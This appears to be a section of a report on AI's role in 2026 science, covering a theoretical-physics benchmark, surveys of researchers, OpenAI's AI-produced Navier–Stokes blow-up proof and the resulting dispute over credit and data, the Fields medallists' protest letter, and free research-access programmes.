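Case reports mostly describe successes, but testing on a fixed set of problems also records failures. The best recent example is *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), which came mainly from university physicists, with one coordinator from Google DeepMind. It contains 50 unpublished problems collected from specialists across theoretical physics. A leading expert could typically solve one in about a day or less, but someone from a neighbouring specialty would need much longer. One problem is to find the width of the patterns that develop when a fluid flows over a flat plate, which requires a three-dimensional simulation. Every answer is a number, or a list of numbers, that would be hard to guess.

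GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right, at an average cost of under $3 a problem. The one it missed, which no model solved, required finding an equation that would produce a given curve. Chandra and colleagues at first thought Astra had got several others wrong. When they checked with the experts who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the human solutions, and Astra's answers matched the corrected ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46, and the two open-weight models in the test scored 27 and 21.

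These scores are impressive, and using unpublished problems removes much of the worry about memorised answers that followed GPT-4's exam results. Some of the experts had used AI tools on their problems, however, and might have leaked material that way. Chandra and colleagues also ran each model only once. Without web access, Astra still solved 46, even though many problems depend on formulas from specialist papers, and the physicists concluded that the leading models had memorised large parts of the literature.

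They called the problems "turn-the-crank" research, in which a physicist applies known techniques to extend a known result. Someone had already judged that each question was worth asking and had an answer. In the physicists' experience, AI agents are poor at both judgments. They choose details that people find uninteresting and do not easily switch to a related, simpler problem when the first proves too hard. By October 2026, according to Chandra and colleagues, agents working alone had solved important open problems in mathematics but had made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics.

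### What scientists report

If AI is speeding up ordinary research, working scientists should notice. In January, OpenAI's *AI as a scientific collaborator* (2026) counted about 1.3 million people a week using ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics, but that figure does not measure what they achieved. Two studies from the autumn of 2026 asked scientists directly, and AI companies were involved in both.

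*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academics on a free ChatGPT plan for researchers. All three authors work for OpenAI, Liao as a contractor. Software sorted the messages by task, which protected the scientists' privacy but meant nobody could check the sorting by hand. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) reports that requests for the model to carry out a whole piece of research on its own made up 0.4%.

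Only 251 of the academics answered survey questions. On average, they estimated that the same work would take 1.9 times as long without AI. When asked about an imaginary discovery in their field that would take ten years without AI, 98% expected AI to speed it up. About half expected the discovery three to six years sooner, and another 22% expected it seven to ten years sooner.

These people had applied for extra access to ChatGPT and then volunteered for a survey about AI. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), a Chinese account of coverage in the journal Nature, reports that Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville thinks people are bad at judging their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are worse at it than most. About 45% of the respondents said the time they spent checking or correcting the model's answers limited its value.

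For *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Slightly fewer than half used AI every day, so the sample was not limited to enthusiasts. Respondents reported saving almost seven hours a week on average. If they worked 40 hours a week, the same work would take about 47 hours without AI, or about 1.2 times as long. OpenAI's respondents estimated a much larger gain. OpenAI's survey asked about eight kinds of research work rather than the whole week, but the choice of respondents probably also explains some of the gap.

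Codreanu and colleagues also found a reason why saving time may not speed up discovery to the same degree. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. AI had made the early stages of research easier, and work was piling up at the experimental stage. In the brain-cell study, for example, the analysis took 32 minutes, but the leads are still untested.

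More than two-thirds of the scientists in OpenAI's study used ChatGPT to generate or refine research ideas. Elisabeth Bik, a research integrity consultant quoted by 许, fears that this will draw people towards the same popular topics. The scientists in the Google survey reported a tilt towards safer questions. Liao said that nobody yet knows how many of the model's ideas end up in papers.

### How the forecasts have fared

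Altman's forecast of novel insights in 2026 has come true, at least in mathematics. The unit distance disproof alone would probably be enough, and OpenAI has since published the ten August results and a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The May disproof used existing tools, and Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". But most good mathematics combines existing tools in new ways, and Altman had not promised more than that.

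Outsiders cannot test his claim to have an AI research intern, because they do not know what the tasks were, who judged them or how human interns would have scored. The claim may well be true, since a human intern who finished a third of day-long tasks without help might be doing fine. The results in mathematics and physics make it more believable but do not settle it, because the goal was an intern for AI research, which OpenAI does in private.

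OpenAI has not reached its goal of an automated AI researcher, which is not due until March 2028. Chandra and colleagues' observations suggest that in October 2026 AI models still lacked the ability to choose good problems and judge when to change direction, although the observations concerned physics and models sold to the public. Unless OpenAI says beforehand what such a researcher must be able to do, Altman could declare this goal reached in the same way as the last one.

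## Who can use the models that make the discoveries

OpenAI made its biggest mathematical discoveries of 2026 with internal models that nobody outside the company could use at the time. It published the results and offered scientists access to the models it sells. In September, one of these results led to a conflict between OpenAI and two mathematicians working on closely related problems.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

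The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density, the main one is

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = −∇*p* + ν∆*u* + *f*

where *u* is the fluid's velocity at each point, *p* is its pressure, ν is its viscosity (internal friction) and *f* is any outside force. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid and the right side is the forces acting on it, so this is Newton's second law. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. The alternative is that its speed somewhere grows without limit in a finite time, which they call a singularity or "blow-up". In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, worth $1 million each.

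OpenAI's system proved that a fluid can blow up, meaning that its speed becomes infinite. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest and, under a smooth outside force, forms a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches. The centre shrinks as it speeds up, which keeps the energy finite. It is easy to calculate a force that balances the equation for a given flow, but hard to keep that force smooth, because the other terms in the equation become enormous near the blow-up and have to cancel very precisely. The proof settles the versions of the prize problem that allow an outside force, but it does not show that a fluid would blow up without one.

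OpenAI published the proof with a version in Lean. Howlett wrote in the Scientific American article *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that this "all but guarantees its correctness". The argument that followed was about credit and data.

OpenAI says its researchers heard rumours on 1 September that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. A new internal model, in training since 28 August, had been doing unusually well in mathematics, so they tried it on all the open Millennium problems. They gave different groups of agents different versions of each problem, along with some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems in about 50 hours by showing that blow-up can occur in the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity.

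The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to pass the most useful ideas between groups. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. The work on Navier–Stokes produced about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars" (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*).

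### The dispute over credit and data

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, an OpenAI rival, announced a proof of blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth outside force 12 hours before OpenAI announced its own result, Quanta Magazine reported. They had a great deal of help from AI models. Their approach came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof uses a similar method, according to Howlett.

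In a public statement, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and then taken the same route to the larger problem. The pair had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on those drafts, but did not claim to know. He also wrote that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI "twice asserted that he wanted Levent removed from authorship". When Buckmaster said he would go public, Bubeck allegedly replied, "Why would you ruin your career?"

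Bubeck denied ever trying to take Alpöge's name off the pair's own work. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, he said they had been discussing whether Buckmaster might be the lead author of a rewritten version of OpenAI's proof, and that he thought it would be inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. He apologised for the remark about Buckmaster's career, calling it an "extremely poor choice of words". Altman said Bubeck and the team had acted with integrity. The two sides disagree about private calls, and no independent body had examined either account when TNW wrote about them.

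Bubeck told Alpöge that the model produced the proof "with very little human input", but Buckmaster said this turned out to be untrue. Buckmaster seems right about how the project ran, since OpenAI's own write-up shows that people at the company chose the problems, moved the agents around and arranged for groups to share ideas. But Bubeck also said that nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics. If so, the mathematics itself probably came from the model.

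It is harder to say how the model arrived at a method so close to the pair's. OpenAI said it had given its agents every version of the problem, including those with an outside force. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, which presumably included papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. If so, they could have found the approach without Buckmaster's drafts. Still, Altman confirmed that OpenAI had started because of rumours about a rival's success, and OpenAI later realised that these concerned Buckmaster and Alpöge. Their work therefore affected when OpenAI tried the problem, even if it did not affect the proof.

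OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before it was public, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. But it acknowledged a small chance that data from the pair's use of its products, stripped of identifying details, had helped improve its models. The timing allows for this, since the pair were using Codex before the new model's training began. Mills reported that OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default, but that people with personal ChatGPT accounts have to opt out. According to TNW, it would help to know which products and plans the pair used and whether OpenAI could train on that data, and to see the agents' logs. The pair can say which products and plans they used, but the logs belong to OpenAI.

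Even if the drafts had no effect, the episode gives scientists a reason to be careful. A company that sells them research tools was also able to put thousands of agents on a neighbouring problem within days of hearing a rumour, and a promise not to train on scientists' data would not prevent that.

### The Fields medallists' letter

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. One of them, Terence Tao, posted the full text on his blog, according to 机器之心's *突发！陶哲轩、邓煜等25位菲尔兹奖得主联合声明* (2026). In his announcement, Tao (2026) invited others to add their names. Howlett wrote in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that many mathematicians shared the medallists' alarm.

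Besides objecting to OpenAI's treatment of two colleagues, the medallists argued that AI companies compete to solve problems first and neglect the slower work of checking results, explaining them and connecting them with the rest of mathematics, according to Voss's (2026) summary in *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof*. They also warned that, as AI learns to produce finished work, other creative professions that depend on intellectual training face the same threat, 财新网 reported in *科技公司疑“截胡”人类成果 25位菲尔兹奖得主联名抗议* (2026).

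A month before the letter, Collas (2026) made a related argument in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*. He wrote that theorems and proofs were always "the residue of the work, not its product", and that the product is human understanding. On this view, a Lean certificate for a proof that nobody understands has little value, because mathematicians cannot teach the proof or use its ideas elsewhere.

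This criticism of the proof seems too harsh. People can study the proof now that it exists, and knowing that the answer is correct should make that easier. The medallists' argument about incentives is stronger. Young mathematicians usually make their names by solving problems, and far fewer will want to spend years explaining a theorem that a company's model proved in four days. OpenAI said it released the result "to report on the substantial progress of our AI models", which is a different goal from helping people understand fluids.

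Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, who had praised OpenAI's unit distance result in May, did not agree with the letter and declined to sign it. He published his response, *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026), on his own blog and Tao's.

### Hundreds of papers at once

OpenAI's next release, on 6 October, was far larger, with 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model containing solutions or progress on 372 problems. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Its success rate was therefore roughly 9%, counting partial progress as success. OpenAI had not published enough information to calculate this rate for its May and August results.

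The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. That is a small share of the 722, but one day is not long enough to find every mistake. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project, which promotes the use of Lean in mathematics. That left around 400 for people to check by other means.

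When OpenAI released its manuscripts on 26 October, it described them as "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise the study of them. This was more candid than presenting them as finished papers. It also partly met the medallists' complaint, because it left people who know the subject to explain the results. But those people have other work, and a company can now produce proofs much faster than they can read them.

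In these releases, OpenAI has been more open with its mathematics than with its models. It published proofs, Lean code for many of them, and some narrated accounts of the model's reasoning, but not the model itself, a description of how it was trained, or a full record of its failures. The missing material matters little to someone who only wants to use a theorem.

The missing material matters more to other people. The failed attempts would show which kinds of problem the model cannot yet solve, and might save others from repeating failed approaches. Researchers who study AI need to run the model themselves to learn how it found a proof, and so does anyone who wants to try the same method on a new problem.

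OpenAI's science blog is also meant as a place for scientists to describe how they use AI. OpenAI's *Our new blog for science* promises practical methods, including how to check the work and "where a method falls short". These methods should help ChatGPT customers use the models, but they don't explain how to build one.

### What academics can get

OpenAI's main answer to concerns about access is to give scientists free subscriptions. On 29 July 2026, five weeks before it started work on the Millennium problems, it launched ChatGPT for Academic Researchers. OpenAI wrote in *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) that the benefits of AI "should not be concentrated in a few companies and well-resourced labs". The company planned to give 100,000 researchers free access through 2027, starting with 10,000 that summer. Each successful applicant could invite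 four collaborators.

Academics who got the offer received a year of access roughly equal to ChatGPT Pro, which costs $200 a month, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). This included GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, then one of OpenAI's most advanced models. But the first round was open only to selected universities with a lot of research activity, and access was already available at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and the École normale supérieure in Paris. Many scientists elsewhere have more trouble getting good tools.

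By 10 August, more than 13,000 people had applied for the 10,000 places. Each could bring up to four collaborators, so together they could have filled up to 65,000 places, and OpenAI decided to choose among eligible applicants by lottery. If every winner had brought four collaborators, there would have been room for only 2,000 applications, or about 15% of them.

OpenAI expanded the programme in November and now aims to reach up to 200,000 researchers, but it made the standard grant less valuable. OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* offers 50,000 new grants, first come, first served. Each covers a researcher and up to two collaborators, so the new round could add up to 150,000 people. The pilot had reached 20,000 researchers in 33 countries, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026). New recipients get ChatGPT Plus, a cheaper plan than Pro, for up to 12 months. Researchers with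 earlier awards keep their original terms.

Plus may well be enough for most scientists, because they mainly use ChatGPT for reading and writing. Those who want to hand over larger pieces of research are more likely to run into its limits. In July, OpenAI reported that nearly 7% of requests from the heaviest fifth of AI users in each field were for tasks that would take a person four hours or more, compared with 3.5% for their colleagues. This suggests that the heaviest users would be most affected by not having the larger plan. It does not prove that more access leads to more ambitious research, because ambitious researchers may simply use AI more.

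Applicants in the November round must be faculty members or postdoctoral researchers who have published in an eligible field in the past three years. By default, OpenAI does not train its models on what they enter, which gives them some of the protection people wanted after Buckmaster's dispute. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* says the company may study how participants use the service and publish the findings in aggregate.

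The programme does not include weights or training data. Axios reported that scientists who study AI itself had asked for both, because without them it is harder to reproduce results or test a model's behaviour independently. A biologist who wants help analysing a genome probably doesn't need the weights.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that formally controls the company, also helps scientists through grants for public health data. Scientists can keep using a public dataset after a subscription runs out, and they can analyse it with any company's model or without one. These grants are closer to what OpenAI promised in 2015 than a free year of ChatGPT is.

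### Does this spread discovery or concentrate it?

There is a good case that cheap access spreads discovery. OpenAI estimates that its ten August results cost about $200 each, the same as a month of ChatGPT Pro. Many university departments could afford far more.

Scientists outside OpenAI have used its public models to prove new results. According to OpenAI, the computer scientists Barna Saha, Yinzhan Xu and Christopher Ye worked out a proof about how efficiently computers can solve certain geometry problems with help from GPT-5.5 Pro, then checked and refined it themselves. It is not clear that someone with only public tools could have produced Buckmaster and Alpöge's Euler result. The pair used Codex and Anthropic's Claude, but Bubeck said they had admitted using internal Anthropic models too.

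The cost of the Navier–Stokes proof supports the opposite view, that whoever owns the most compute will solve the largest problems. "Millions of dollars" means at least $2 million, which is at least 1,000 times the $2,000 that OpenAI estimated for all ten August results together, and 10,000 times the average for one of them. At list prices, $2 million would pay for a year of ChatGPT Pro for about 830 scientists. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI based the August estimate on its public prices and left out any failed attempts, and its executives did not itemise the cost of the September effort. Neither omission is likely to explain a gap this large.

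OpenAI's advantage came from its internal model as well as its money. A government or a large university could find $2 million for a famous problem, but it could not have bought access to that model, which was significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. According to Bubeck, OpenAI's team succeeded without research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, which weakens the hope that specialists will stay ahead of AI companies because they know their subjects better.

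OpenAI's early access to its own models may give it only a temporary advantage. GPT-6 Astra went on sale in September, a month after OpenAI published the ten results from an internal version of it. If OpenAI releases other internal models as quickly, scientists will soon be able to use the models that solved the last set of problems. That would be enough for most science, where it hardly matters who gets a tool first. It would do little for someone racing to solve a problem, since OpenAI's agents needed less than four days and mathematicians give most of the credit to whoever finishes first.

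Concentration is also likely to be less severe outside mathematics. In mathematics, the owner of the best model can go from choosing a problem to publishing a checked proof without anyone else's help. A biologist still has to run an experiment to test a model's idea, and most laboratories and patients are outside AI companies.

Both views are therefore right, but about different problems. At $200 a solution, scientists can work on thousands of questions that interest them and that OpenAI will never look at. OpenAI said in July that its strategy was to let researchers choose the questions and not "try to solve them all ourselves", but its conduct in September did not match this for the most famous problems.

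Bubeck said he had wanted to let Buckmaster and Alpöge use OpenAI's internal model to try to get from Euler to Navier–Stokes themselves, but did not know how to handle giving the company's technology to an Anthropic employee. Astronomers have a better arrangement for sharing telescopes that few universities could afford alone. They submit proposals, and a committee of other astronomers decides who gets time. OpenAI could allocate some time on its internal models in the same way, without giving anyone the weights.
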